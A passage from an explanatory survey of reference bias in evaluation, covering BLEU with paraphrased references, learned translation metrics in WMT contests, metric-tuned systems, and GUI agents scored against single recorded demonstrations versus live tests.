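| BLEU, better-rated of two paraphrases | 12.4 | 12.8 | 13.0 |

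Only the two reference sets made up entirely of paraphrases gave the right order, and their margins of 0.2 points could easily change on another test set. The disappearance of a large error is more convincing, since the official reference had put the worst system 4.8 points above the one with post-editing.

Scoring against the paraphrases ranked these systems better than scoring against the official reference, even though the paraphrases matched much less of each system's output. The systems scored higher overall against the official reference, but it favoured some of them unfairly. Failing to credit good translations may not distort a ranking if every system loses about the same amount.

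The evidence is narrow, because all of it comes from translation into German. In the 2018 contest, paraphrasing raised τ for BLEU from 0.75 to 0.91, and other metrics improved too. In the 2019 contest, most other metrics also improved, but TER, an edit-distance metric, stayed at 0.71 with the paraphrase of the official reference. Mathur, Wei and colleagues (2020) report in *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* that WMT's organisers adopted the idea the following year, supplying a paraphrased reference for English to German.

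Zouhar and Bojar's results point partly in the other direction. Of their four Czech translations of the same English news text, the most expensive was written by specialists in translation studies, who deliberately restructured sentences to avoid translationese. Yet it was a slightly worse reference than an ordinary professional translation, with an average correlation of 0.147 against 0.154 across six metrics. Their explanation is that the systems' output was close to translationese, so a restructured reference matched it less well. Averaging the scores from all four translations did help, raising the correlation to 0.166, and in a larger pool that included edited versions, the gains continued up to about seven references.

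These findings conflict less than they seem to. Zouhar and Bojar scored individual sentences, where the score from a single reference depends partly on chance and adding references reduces that noise. Freitag and colleagues ranked whole systems, where most of that noise averages out but a shared bias remains. The methods also differ, since averaging the scores from separate references is not the same as using BLEU to count matches against all of them at once. The Czech data set was too small to test whether the results would hold for whole systems.

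### Paraphrases written by machine

Paying linguists to rewrite every reference is expensive, so Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used language models instead. In *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing*, they added up to 20 paraphrases to each reference for the seven into-English language pairs in the 2019 contest.

BLEU's average correlation with human ratings of the systems was 0.905 with the original reference alone. Adding five paraphrases raised it to between 0.922 and 0.929, depending on the method, and adding 10 or 20 brought no further improvement. The best metric for each language pair in the contest averaged 0.985, so paraphrasing closed only a small part of the gap.

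More varied paraphrases generally helped more. The best of the methods that aimed for variety chose words partly at random. Its paraphrases were the most varied but the least faithful to the original meaning. Variety explains only part of the gain, since a method that produced five nearly identical paraphrases still reached 0.922. The first paraphrase usually made the largest difference.

The paraphrases' relevance to the systems' output also mattered. In another method, Bawden and colleagues found phrases that were missing from the reference but common in the better systems' output, and forced the paraphraser to include them. To avoid rewarding those systems for their own wording, they took the phrases from one half of the systems and tested on the other half. These paraphrases were among the least varied, yet using them gave the highest average correlation, 0.930. The method was erratic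 for individual sentences, and it made BLEU much worse on translations from Kazakh.

Even paraphrases written by people helped only to a limited extent. Two native English speakers wrote five very different versions of each reference for 500 sentences translated from German. Adding these versions raised BLEU's correlation from 0.895 to 0.948. The best automatic method reached 0.939, although the human versions were about twice as varied in vocabulary. When BLEU was used to pick the better of two translations of a sentence, the human paraphrases corrected its choice in 8.30% of cases but spoiled a correct choice in 6.46%. Each new reference adds fragments that bad translations can match as well as good ones.

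Later work with stronger language models is more encouraging. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) reports that varied references from a GPT-3.5 model consistently improved metrics on three language pairs from the 2022 contest, even a metric based on a language model. Summarisation has a similar problem. *References Matter* (2025) reports that when researchers rank summarisation systems by counting matching word sequences, the ranking depends heavily on whose summary serves as the reference. Adding more human summaries makes the ranking more stable.

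### What the extra references cost

HyTER's networks are by far the most time-consuming option. Dreyer and Marcu recommended two or three annotators per sentence, which takes 4 to 7.5 hours. Bojar and colleagues estimated that their own networks for 50 sentences took about 200 hours, roughly the time needed to translate 3,003 sentences once. BLEU's correlation with human rankings was 0.69 with these single translations and 0.78 with the networks. But the comparison is biased towards the networks, because the annotators could draw on several existing translations of each sentence.

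Freitag and colleagues recommended a single paraphrased reference. Commissioning two and keeping the better version of each sentence improved the results only slightly, and only for some metrics, but would cost more than twice as much. For sentence-level scores, Zouhar and Bojar found that with two or three times the price of the cheapest translation, it was better to buy higher-quality references for some sentences than a second reference for all of them. With a larger budget, it was better to buy several references per sentence.

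Machine-made references cost less but need checking. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) made references for the 2026 contest, which included ten language pairs with no human reference, by generating candidates with seven models and using automatic quality scores to choose among them. Their first method chose text in the wrong language for about 150 of 3,277 documents, often fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh or Belarusian. They fixed this by adding a language check.

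Human references are no longer a clear standard of quality either. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that expert raters placed at least one machine system above the human reference in all three language pairs examined from the 2024 contest.

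## Translation metrics trained on human judgments

BLEU credits only exact matches, however many references it has. A *learned metric* is a model trained on translations with human quality ratings to predict the rating people would give a new translation. The best-known families are COMET and Google's MetricX. They handle synonyms and changes of word order much better than BLEU does, but their scores depend on the ratings and translation systems represented in their training data.

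### How the models produce a score

COMET-22, the 2022 version of COMET, takes the source, the translation and a reference as input. A language model called an *encoder* turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The rest of the network combines the embeddings into one score. Training adjusts the network to bring its scores closer to human ratings. As Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, the ratings came from the WMT contests of 2017 to 2019 and from another collection of rated translations.

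Linear B's "will not attend" and the reference's "would boycott" mean nearly the same thing, so their embeddings should be similar. The same applies to a sentence that gives the same facts in a different order.

MetricX-25 builds on Gemma 3, a Google language model with 12 billion parameters. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe turning it into an encoder and adding a *regression head*, a final layer that outputs a number instead of a word. The model takes the source, reference and translation together, each labelled with its language. In one example, the reference has "a draught from a grave" and the translation has "a draft from a grave". The label specifies British English, so "draft" is a misspelling.

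Juraska and colleagues first trained the model on ratings from 0 to 100, which were given mostly by non-experts and cover nearly 50 language pairs. They then trained it on a mixture of these ratings and MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) scores, which exist for only a few language pairs. For MQM, professional translators mark each error, and a minor error usually counts for 1 point and a major one for 5. The team also added artificial bad examples, such as fluent text unrelated to the source, because the contest data contain too few of them.

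A *reference-free metric*, also called a quality estimation metric, compares the translation directly with the source. CometKiwi is a reference-free metric related to COMET. MetricX-25 works with or without a reference because it was trained on both kinds of example. On English-to-German segments from the 2024 contest, leaving out the reference lowered its agreement with human comparisons only slightly, from 55.5% to 54.8%. A reference-free metric can't penalise a translation for differing from a reference, but its training can still bias it towards a certain kind of translation.

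### What the metrics learn from their training data

On ordinary text, metrics trained on human ratings follow human judgments much more closely than BLEU does. *Beyond Literal Mapping* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how well several metrics correlated with human scores for individual English-to-German translations from the 2023 contest. BLEU scored 0.19, COMET 0.43 and MetricX-23 0.59. The reference-free version of MetricX-23 did best, at 0.63.

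However, a metric can predict ratings without checking whether a translation is accurate. Lavie and colleagues' comparison included a control metric that was trained on WMT ratings but given only the translation, with no source or reference, so it could assess fluency but not accuracy. Yet it ranked translation systems slightly better than CometKiwi did, scoring 0.572 against 0.526. (Another control metric, which used only the source and so couldn't distinguish between systems, scored 0.509.) Fluency and accuracy often go together, which may be enough to make such a metric look useful.

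Learned metrics are also less reliable on unfamiliar material. Lavie and colleagues warn that these metrics do worse in subject areas missing from their training data and tend to give low scores to translations into low-resource languages. In 2025, some systems translated into Serbian in the Latin alphabet, although the task required Cyrillic. When the organisers tested how well each metric identified catastrophically bad Serbian translations, COMET-22 reached an F1 of 42% even at its best cut-off score, compared with 86% for a second human annotator.

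Learned metrics also have difficulty distinguishing between good translations. Kanojia and colleagues tested three learned metrics that don't use reference translations on human-rated translations from the 2025 contest. The metrics picked the translation that people preferred only 56–58% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Among the best-rated translations of each paragraph, the correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX-24 but only 0.07 for CometKiwi. A valid but unusual translation is often compared with other good ones, which is where these metrics are weakest.

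### The WMT25 comparison

In November 2025, Lavie and colleagues published a comparison of 48 automatic raters, from BLEU to general-purpose language models prompted for a quality score. The results below cover 14 language pairs with human references. The system score measures how closely a metric and the human ratings agree on which of two systems is better and how certain that is. The segment score is the share of cases in which they agree on which of two translations of the same text is better, or that the two are tied. Most segments were paragraphs.

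| Rater | Uses a reference | Trained on ratings | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt | no | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref (OpenAI's o3 with a prompt) | yes | no | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1 | yes | no | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | yes | no | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | yes | no | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | yes | no | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25, reference version | yes | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
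| COMET-22 | yes | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | no | yes | 0.526 | 0.484 |

Language models were best at ranking systems, but three older reference-based metrics did better on individual segments. YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare the embeddings of individual words in the translation and the reference, while chrF counts matching runs of characters. None of the three was trained on human ratings, although metrics trained that way had outperformed them in other recent years.

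The organisers call the segment result surprising and say that it needs further analysis. They had deliberately chosen difficult source texts, the segments were longer and fewer than before, and the languages were more varied. Any of these changes could have hurt metrics trained on data from earlier contests. They also tried a different formula for comparing system rankings, but the results hardly changed.

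YiSi-1's lead over COMET-22 on segments was also small, at about two more correct calls per hundred. This is weak evidence that matching a reference is better than learning from ratings, but it shows that learned metrics can lose their advantage when the test material changes.

### Systems tuned to the metric

The translation systems may be part of the explanation, because developers use learned metrics to improve them as well as to test them. One method is to generate many translations of a sentence and keep the one with the highest score. Another, *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, keeps the candidate that scores best on average when the other candidates serve as references. Developers can also use the metric's score as the reward when training the system.

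All three methods exploit the metric's errors along with its knowledge. Suppose a metric's score is a translation's true quality plus an error, and a system has three candidates:

| Candidate | True quality | Metric's error | Metric's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | −2 | 78 |
| B | 78 | +1 | 79 |
| C | 75 | +6 | 81 |

The system keeps C, the worst of the three, because the metric overrates it the most. Evaluating the system with the same metric repeats the error and shows a gain of 3 points over A, although quality has fallen by 5. Selection can still improve translations on average if the metric's errors are small compared with the differences in quality, but its scores will overstate the improvement.

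To test the effect of tuning, Lavie and colleagues repeated the system comparison with only those systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22's score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while YiSi-1's barely changed, from 0.791 to 0.789, so the gap shrank from 0.082 to 0.019. Tuning may explain most of COMET-22's deficit in ranking systems, although the excluded systems could also have differed in other ways. The organisers did not repeat this test for segments, so the surprising segment-level result remains unexplained. They advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

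The same problem affects the WMT contest itself, which publishes an automatic ranking before the human ratings are ready. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that this ranking may favour systems that use a metric to choose among candidate translations. For most languages, the ranking averages five scores: MetricX-24 and XCOMET (a later COMET model) with references, CometKiwi without one, and two prompted language models. The language models were meant to offset the bias, but some teams had used scores from the same prompting method as a reward in training. The learned metrics also tend to agree, so averaging them doesn't cancel their shared errors.

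For English to Egyptian Arabic, the choice of metric changed which system scored best. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first overall, with the best or joint-best score on all three learned metrics. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, gave it 75.0 and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.5, although Gemini came eighth overall. Tuning to the learned metrics would produce this pattern, but the scores alone can't show that it happened. GPT-4.1 gave its own translations 84.1, so its judgments may be biased too.

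Human ratings replace the automatic ranking only for the systems that people evaluate, usually 18 per language pair. Kocmi and colleagues chose most of these systems by their automatic scores, and the automatic ranking is final for the systems that people don't evaluate. A good system that nobody tuned to a metric could therefore miss the human evaluation that would have corrected its score.

### When the reference is worse than the translation

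Reference-based metrics have a further problem if the reference is no longer the best translation. In *REBEAL*, Kim and colleagues checked how expert raters had scored the human references in WMT contests from 2022 to 2024. The reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023. In 2024, machine systems beat the references in all three pairs. The reference ranked second for Japanese to Chinese and eighth for English to Spanish, and the two English-to-German references ranked sixth and ninth.

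From 2022 to 2024, raters marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. The highest figures, from 2022 and 2023, partly reflect stricter marking, since the raters also found the most errors in the machine translations for those pairs. In 2024, the range was 19% to 48%.

To test how metrics respond to a bad reference, Kim and colleagues corrupted references in seven ways, such as adding typos, reversing the meaning or replacing names, and left the translation unchanged. Their *violation rate* is the share of segments for which the translation scores higher with the corrupted reference than with the clean one:

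violation rate = (segments where *M*(*h*, *r*′) > *M*(*h*, *r*)) / (all segments)

Here *M* is the metric, *h* the translation, *r* the clean reference and *r*′ the corrupted one. If a translation scores 80 with the clean reference and 83 with the corrupted one, that segment is a violation. If three out of ten segments are violations, the rate is 0.3.

A bad reference can do harm even when the violation rate is low. When Kim and colleagues replaced the reference with a neighbouring sentence, MetricX-24's violation rate was 0.04, but its average score for the same translations fell by 7.1 points on a 25-point scale. The measure counts that fall as correct behaviour, although good translations lost points because of a faulty reference. An ideal metric would have detected from the source that the reference was wrong and would not have changed the score.

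Replacing names gave the most striking results. Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems using clean references and again using corrupted ones, then counted how many of the 36 pairs of systems changed order.

| Metric | Violation rate, swapped names | Pairs that changed order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.98 | 6–8 |
| BERTScore | 0.95 | 5–7 |
| XCOMET | 0.27 | 2–3 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.23 | 1–3 |

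XCOMET and MetricX-24 gave a higher score to the version corrupted by a name swap in only about a quarter of segments, so Kim and colleagues' conclusion that no metric detects a swapped name is too strong for these two. The rates rose to 38% for XCOMET and 30% for MetricX-24 in segments with just one or a few names.

The chrF result is also hard to believe. Swapping names raised its average score by 43 points, although replacing a name leaves most of a sentence's characters unchanged. A published example suggests a reason. The clean German reference means roughly "When it is charged, I have a runtime of about 4 hours", while the version with a swapped name means "Weber charged, it lasts about 4 hours". The wording differs throughout, and the English source contains no name. If many of the corrupted references came from a different translation, perhaps one closer to the systems' output, the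 higher scores and the changes in order may be due more to wording than to names. That would still be evidence of reference bias, but not of a blind spot for names.

A smaller test used real errors by human translators. Kim and colleagues scored one English-to-German reference translation against the other on 288 segments where the scored translation had no marked errors. XCOMET's average score was 0.961 when the other reference also had no marked errors and 0.910 when it had some. The average for CometKiwi, which doesn't use a reference, fell at least as much, from 0.963 to 0.895. The segments with flawed references were probably harder to translate, so this test gives no sign that natural errors in a reference distort XCOMET's scores.

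Lavie and colleagues' results also suggest that learned metrics depend less on the reference. They compared five language pairs where human raters ranked the reference clearly first with three where it ranked near the middle. Agreement with the human ranking of systems was about 0.15 lower in the second group for BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1, but only 0.04 lower for COMET-22. With so few language pairs, other differences between the languages could explain part of this gap.

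An imperfect reference can still be useful. Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by chrF on 1,363 segments from the 2026 contest, once against human references and once against their own machine-made ones. The two rankings agreed about equally well with the human raters' ranking, with a Kendall's τ of 0.82 for the human references and 0.83 for the machine-made ones. But across the whole contest, GPT-5.5 got the highest chrF score against the machine-made references, while human raters placed it eighth. GPT-5.5 had written 23% of those references, so its translations were partly being compared with its own output.

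### Slang, poetry and novels

Learned metrics should struggle most with translations that are good because they depart from the source's wording. Tian and colleagues tested this on social media posts, culture-specific expressions, poetry and literary prose, translated between Chinese and English. Ten systems translated each text, and at least two annotators with translation degrees rated every translation on a five-point scale, for 7,530 scores in all. If the annotators disagreed too much about a text, they had to rate it again.

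The overall figure below averages several measures of agreement with human ratings of both systems and single translations. The last column gives the rank correlation with the human ranking of the ten English-to-Chinese systems, where 100 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Metric | Uses a reference | Overall agreement | Ranking of systems, English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a prompt (GEMBA-DA) | no | 77.2 | 95.2 |
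| COMET | yes | 69.0 | 79.4 |
| BLEU | yes | 64.9 | 91.5 |
| MetricX-24 | yes | 56.2 | 29.7 |
| XCOMET | yes | 54.5 | 40.6 |
| CometKiwi | no | 42.8 | −1.8 |
| MetricX-24 without a reference | no | 41.7 | 12.7 |

MetricX-24 and XCOMET did worse than BLEU, and CometKiwi's ranking of the Chinese translations had essentially no correlation with the human ranking. Tian and colleagues attribute the weakness of reference-free metrics to training on mostly literal or formal text. They give an example in which learned metrics score a literal mistranslation above a good idiomatic version, but they don't measure how often this happens.

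Having a reference raised MetricX-24's overall agreement from 41.7 to 56.2, which also goes against the idea that references are the main obstacle to crediting unusual translations. A reference can supply the meaning of a slang term or an allusion that the metric would otherwise miss. However, the references may have favoured Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the ten systems, because most of the references began as drafts by the related Gemini 3.0 Pro and annotators edited only 29% of the references.

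Literary translation is a more direct test, because published translators often restructure sentences on purpose. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 keen readers to compare published English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with translations by AI agents. The readers weren't told which was which and could not reliably guess. They first read about 8,000 words of each version, then compared the two side by side in passages of about 300 words.

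Readers preferred the human version in 522 of 772 judgments of single passages (68%). After reading the whole excerpts, they preferred it in 19 of 30 cases, which is too few to rule out chance. All the automatic metrics gave the machine versions higher average scores. Their correlation with the readers' choices was between −0.075 and −0.318, so scores tended, weakly, to be higher for the version that readers liked less. In one Polish novel, the machine version has "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing". The published translation has "your legs won't do what they're told to", which one reader found much easier and more natural.

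Ferstler and colleagues tested only MetricX and CometKiwi, both run without references, and a language model that answers a list of questions about the translation. None of these could have marked the human versions down for differing from a reference. The metrics may have learned to give higher scores to translations that stay close to the source, but they also check the translation against the source, whereas the readers compared the English texts for clarity, style and enjoyment. A free translation could please readers and still lose some of the original meaning.

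Readers didn't always prefer the human version either. For one novel, they chose the machine's version in 88% of judgments. The language-model metric gave the machine versions an average of 0.996 out of 1, against 0.920 for the published translations. The machine versions may have scored higher partly because the AI agents had used a modified version of the metric's questions to review and revise them.

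## Screen-operating agents scored against one recorded demonstration

Most tasks on a phone, website or desktop program can be done in several ways, but a common test for screen-operating agents compares each step they take with a single recorded demonstration.

PixelHelp, a small phone dataset, used this kind of scoring in 2020, but much of today's practice comes from two larger datasets released in 2023. Mind2Web has over 2,000 tasks on 137 websites, and Android in the Wild has more than 700,000 demonstrations across 357 apps and websites (Sager, Meyer et al., 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*).

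### How the grader scores a step

At each step, the agent gets the instruction, the current screenshot and the demonstrator's earlier actions, and predicts the next action. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) describe Mind2Web's scoring rule in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*. A step succeeds only if the agent picks the same element on the page as the demonstrator and the same operation, including any text to type. A task succeeds only if every step does, so an agent that matches 80% of steps would fully match a five-step task only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), if its mismatches are independent.

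Two 2026 papers, *GUI-Libra* and *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, still score agents step by step against a demonstration. For clicks on Android screens, GUI-Libra's grader finds the element nearest to the agent's click and checks whether the demonstrator clicked the same one. Some other papers accept any click within a fixed distance of the target, so scores on the same dataset aren't always comparable.

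In *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw an agent reopen the last closed browser tab sometimes with the shortcut Ctrl+Shift+T and sometimes through the history menu, which takes many more steps. If the demonstrator used the menu, the grader marks the shortcut as wrong, although it finishes the task at once.

### What a mismatch can and can't prove

*GUI-Libra* formalises this problem. Each screen has a set of valid actions, meaning those that correctly advance the task, but the recording contains only one of them. The grader gives 1 for the recorded action and 0 for any other. An action that scores 1 is therefore always valid, but one that scores 0 may be valid too.

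Scoring against a recorded demonstration also depends on the recording being correct. *GUI-Libra* reports that about 20% of steps in AndroidControl, a widely used set of phone demonstrations, have the wrong action type or screen position. The researchers used a vision-language model to compare each recorded action with a written description of the step, and kept 398 of 500 test examples. An agent scored against the faulty labels could gain credit for repeating a recorded mistake and lose credit for avoiding it.

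The analysis uses five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *M* | The match score: how often the agent picks the recorded action, averaged over the recorded screens |
| *η* | The uncredited valid share: how often it picks a different valid action on those screens |
| *J* | The probability that the agent completes the task when it acts for itself |
| *H* | The maximum number of steps |
| *C* | The state-mismatch coefficient: how much more often the agent reaches a screen at some step than that screen occurs in the recordings, taking the largest such ratio |

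If a screen makes up 2% of the recordings but the agent is on it 10% of the time at step three, the ratio for that screen is 5. *C* is the largest ratio over all screens and steps, and is never below 1. The theorem is

*J* ≥ 1 − *H* × *C* × (1 − *M* − *η*)

It assumes that the recorded actions are valid, that every failed run contains at least one invalid action, and that the agent never reaches a screen missing from the recordings.

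The proof starts from the recorded screens, where the agent picks an invalid action with probability 1 − *M* − *η*. On the screens it reaches by itself, this probability is at most *C* times as high. Over *H* steps, the chance of at least one invalid action is at most the sum of the chances at each step, and so at most *H* × *C* × (1 − *M* − *η*). A run can't fail without an invalid action, so the chance of failure is no higher than that.

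Suppose an agent on a five-step task matches the recording 80% of the time, picks another valid action 15% of the time and makes a mistake 5% of the time. If *C* is 1, the agent completes at least 75% of its tasks. That guaranteed minimum falls to 50% if *C* is 2 and to zero if *C* is 4.

With real scores, the theorem usually guarantees nothing. GUI-Libra's best model matched 50.5% of steps on a corrected version of Mind2Web, where tasks take about seven steps. Even with *C* at its minimum of 1, there is no guarantee unless the model also picked uncredited valid actions more than 35% of the time. The theorem is more useful for identifying what a match score leaves out, *η* and *C*, than for predicting success.

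An example in *GUI-Libra* shows how much *η* can matter. Two agents each make one choice among three actions: the recorded one, another valid one and an invalid one.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the recorded action | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Picks the other valid action | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Picks the invalid action | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Match score (*M*) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Success (*J*) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Agent 2 has twice the match score but fails half the time. *H* and *C* are both 1, so the bound is exact and gives 1 − (1 − 0.2 − 0.7) = 0.9 for Agent 1. The grader ranks Agent 2 first because it gives no credit for the other valid action. Agent 1's lead on that action is much larger than Agent 2's lead on the recorded one.

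### Screens the agent never sees

Accepting the shortcut as a second correct answer would fix only part of the problem in the browser example. After the agent proposes Ctrl+Shift+T, the next screenshot still shows an open menu, because that is what the demonstrator saw. The agent then has to continue the demonstrator's plan instead of its own. The test never shows the screens the agent would have reached, so it can't measure how well the agent would have handled them.

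The coefficient *C* is meant to capture this difference, but it works only for screens that appear in the recordings. *GUI-Libra* counts the instruction and the agent's history as part of the state, and these datasets usually have one demonstration per task. On a strict reading of this definition, any departure from the recording leads to a state outside the data, where the theorem no longer applies, so it doesn't cover most agents that follow their own strategy.

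A recording can also hide mistakes, as it did with Agent Y's wrong refund. After a mistake, the agent still gets the next recorded screen, whereas in real use it might be stuck on the wrong page. An agent's step score can therefore be too low because valid alternatives count as errors, or too high because mistakes don't carry over into later steps.

### Recorded and live scores

A live test lets the agent act in a working app or website and checks whether it completes the task. Sager and colleagues cite the results of SeeAct, an agent that Zheng and colleagues built on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read screenshots. SeeAct's task success rate was 12% against the recordings and 36% on live websites. They explain the gap by noting that a task often has several workable plans, and add that the recorded test gives an agent no room to explore or correct its errors. If SeeAct would also have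 succeeded live on every task where it fully matched the recording, two-thirds of its live successes received no credit in the recorded test.

Zheng and colleagues also report a live success rate of 51.1%, but people carried out the model's written plans by hand in that test, so the figure measures only planning.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UItron*, compared recorded and live results on popular Chinese phone apps. All the figures below are percentages.

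| Agent | Steps matched | Tasks fully matched | Tasks completed live |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4 | 29.3 | 38.9 |
| UItron-7B | 82.7 | 40.5 | 44.4 |
| UItron-72B | 84.1 | 47.4 | 54.1 |

The agents ranked in the same order on all three measures, and each did better live than on fully matched tasks. But the live results for UItron come from versions with extra training, so UI-TARS is the only agent for which both scores come from the same model. It scored 9.6 points higher live.

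Even that comparison is flawed, because the recorded test had 109 tasks and the live test used only 86 of them, leaving out tasks with problems such as failed logins. UI-TARS fully matched about 32 tasks. If all of these were among the 86, its recorded score on the smaller set would be 37%, almost the same as its live score. This is an extreme case, but dropping tasks could explain much of the rise. The live scores also relied on GPT-4o to judge whether each task was complete, rather than on a check of the phone itself.

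*GUI-Libra* tested many more systems both on recordings and live, though on different tasks. The live Android results below come from AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks that run on simulated phones and are scored by an automatic check of the phone's final state. One task would not start, so the scores cover the other 115. The OpenAI models used a second model, UGround, to locate the elements to click.

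| System | Steps matched, AndroidControl (%) | Tasks completed live, AndroidWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra-8B | 64.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5 with UGround | 61.3 | 48.7 |
| GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o with UGround | 57.0 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5-mini with UGround | 52.8 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.5 | 7.8 |

GUI-Libra-3B and GPT-4o have almost the same match score, but GPT-4o completed 17 percentage points more of the live tasks. GPT-5-mini matched fewer steps than GUI-Libra-3B but did far better on the live tasks. Similarly, on the web, GUI-Libra-8B matched 50.5% of Mind2Web steps and GPT-4.1 only 40.1%, but GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher on live websites, 29.7% to 28.0%.

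The GUI-Libra models learned partly from other demonstrations in AndroidControl and Mind2Web, which may have taught them the demonstrators' habits as well as how to do the tasks. Statistical translation systems had a similar advantage over Systran when their training text and the references both came from parliamentary proceedings. But the live tasks differed from the recorded ones, and the larger OpenAI models may be better at long tasks. The table therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from reference bias.

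### Lost credit and recovery from errors

An agent can score higher in a live test than against a recording because it took a valid path that the recording lacked, in which case the grader was wrong to mark an error. It can also score higher because it made a real mistake and then corrected it. The grader was then right about the step, but the recorded test didn't measure the agent's ability to recover.

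Suppose an agent is doing a five-step task. At each step, it picks the recorded action 80% of the time, another valid action 10% of the time and an invalid action 10% of the time. It recovers from half of its invalid actions, and the steps are independent.

| Requirement for success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Every action matches the recording | 0.8⁵ = 33% |
| Every action is valid | 0.9⁵ = 59% |
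| Every action is valid or the agent recovers from it | 0.95⁵ = 77% |

Of the 44-point gap between the recorded and live scores, 26 points are lost credit and 18 are recovery. Another agent could have the same gap with no lost credit. To separate lost credit from recovery, someone has to judge whether each of the agent's departures from the recording was valid. Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher live scores in their test to exploration and recovery, but they don't report how many departures were valid, so some of the gain could be lost credit.

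The theorem's guarantee treats every invalid action as if it ruined the run. An agent can do much better than this, partly because it can recover from invalid actions.

One GUI-Libra experiment suggests that, besides missing valid alternatives, scoring against recordings can understate how much written reasoning helps an agent. The researchers trained and ran a 3-billion-parameter model with and without written reasoning before each action. Without the reasoning, its live score on AndroidWorld fell from 25.2% to 12.2%, while its match score fell only from 55.8% to 48.7% on AndroidControl and rose slightly on Mind2Web. This may be because the recording supplies a correct history at every step, whereas in a live run the agent has to deal with the results of its own actions.

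### Why the two scores often agree

Recorded tests can still rank agents in roughly the right order. Wang and colleagues built AgentNetBench from 100 recorded Windows and macOS tasks and report that its ranking generally matches the ranking on OSWorld-Verified, a live test of desktop tasks. The OSWorld-Verified results are for runs of up to 100 steps.

| Agent | Steps matched, AgentNetBench (%) | Tasks completed live, OSWorld-Verified (%) |
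|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1 | 34.8 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2 | 26.6 |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8 | 3.9 |

Nine of the ten pairs of agents are in the same order on both tests. In the tenth, OpenCUA-7B beat OpenAI's agent on the recordings but did worse live. Like the GUI-Libra models, OpenCUA-7B had been trained on demonstrations from the same collection as the test, and OpenAI's agent had not. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this helped the OpenCUA models.

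AndroidControl and AndroidWorld also rank the systems in *GUI-Libra* in broadly similar order, despite the large exceptions above. Across the 17 systems with scores on both, the rank correlation is about 0.8.

This can hold even if agents lose a lot of credit, because, as with translations, the order doesn't change if every agent loses about the same amount. Even unequal losses may not reverse the order if some agents are far more capable than others. Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed 5% of the live tasks and OpenCUA-32B about 35%, so any reasonable test should separate them. The recordings are least reliable for comparing agents of similar ability that learned from different data, as BLEU was for translation systems. Agents should also lose less credit on AgentNetBench than on most recorded tests because it accepts several correct actions per step.

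A match score can also mislead by giving too little weight to an important step. On AgentNetBench, OpenAI's agent correctly ended the task in 80% of the relevant steps, against 44% for OpenCUA-7B. Each task ends only once, so this difference hardly affects the average over all steps, but an agent that fails to stop can spoil a finished task. This could partly explain why OpenAI's agent did better in live tests, and it is unrelated to the penalty for valid alternatives.

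Live tests take more work to set up, and websites change between runs. Wang and colleagues ran one agent 16 times on OSWorld with randomness turned off and only small differences between runs, such as the system date. It completed about 20% of the tasks in a single run, but completed 39% at least once across the 16 runs. Scores also depend on the software around the model. In *GUI-Libra*, adding a module that summarises each step raised one model's AndroidWorld score from 27.0% to 36.5%.

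Sager and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both scores where possible, step success because others can reproduce it and live task success because it measures what the agent can do. They describe the share of fully matched tasks as a lower bound on true success. That is reasonable if the live app still behaves as it did in the recording, because an agent that matches every step would then complete the task. The step score isn't a lower bound on task success, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B matched 67% of steps but completed only 5% of live tasks.

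### Using the match as a training reward

Developers also use the match to train agents. In *GUI-Libra*, the model proposes eight actions for a recorded screen and gets a reward for each one that matches the demonstration. Training then makes actions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Despite the flaws in the reward, GUI-Libra's 3B model completed 25.2% of the AndroidWorld tasks after this training, up from 13.0% after learning to imitate demonstrations.

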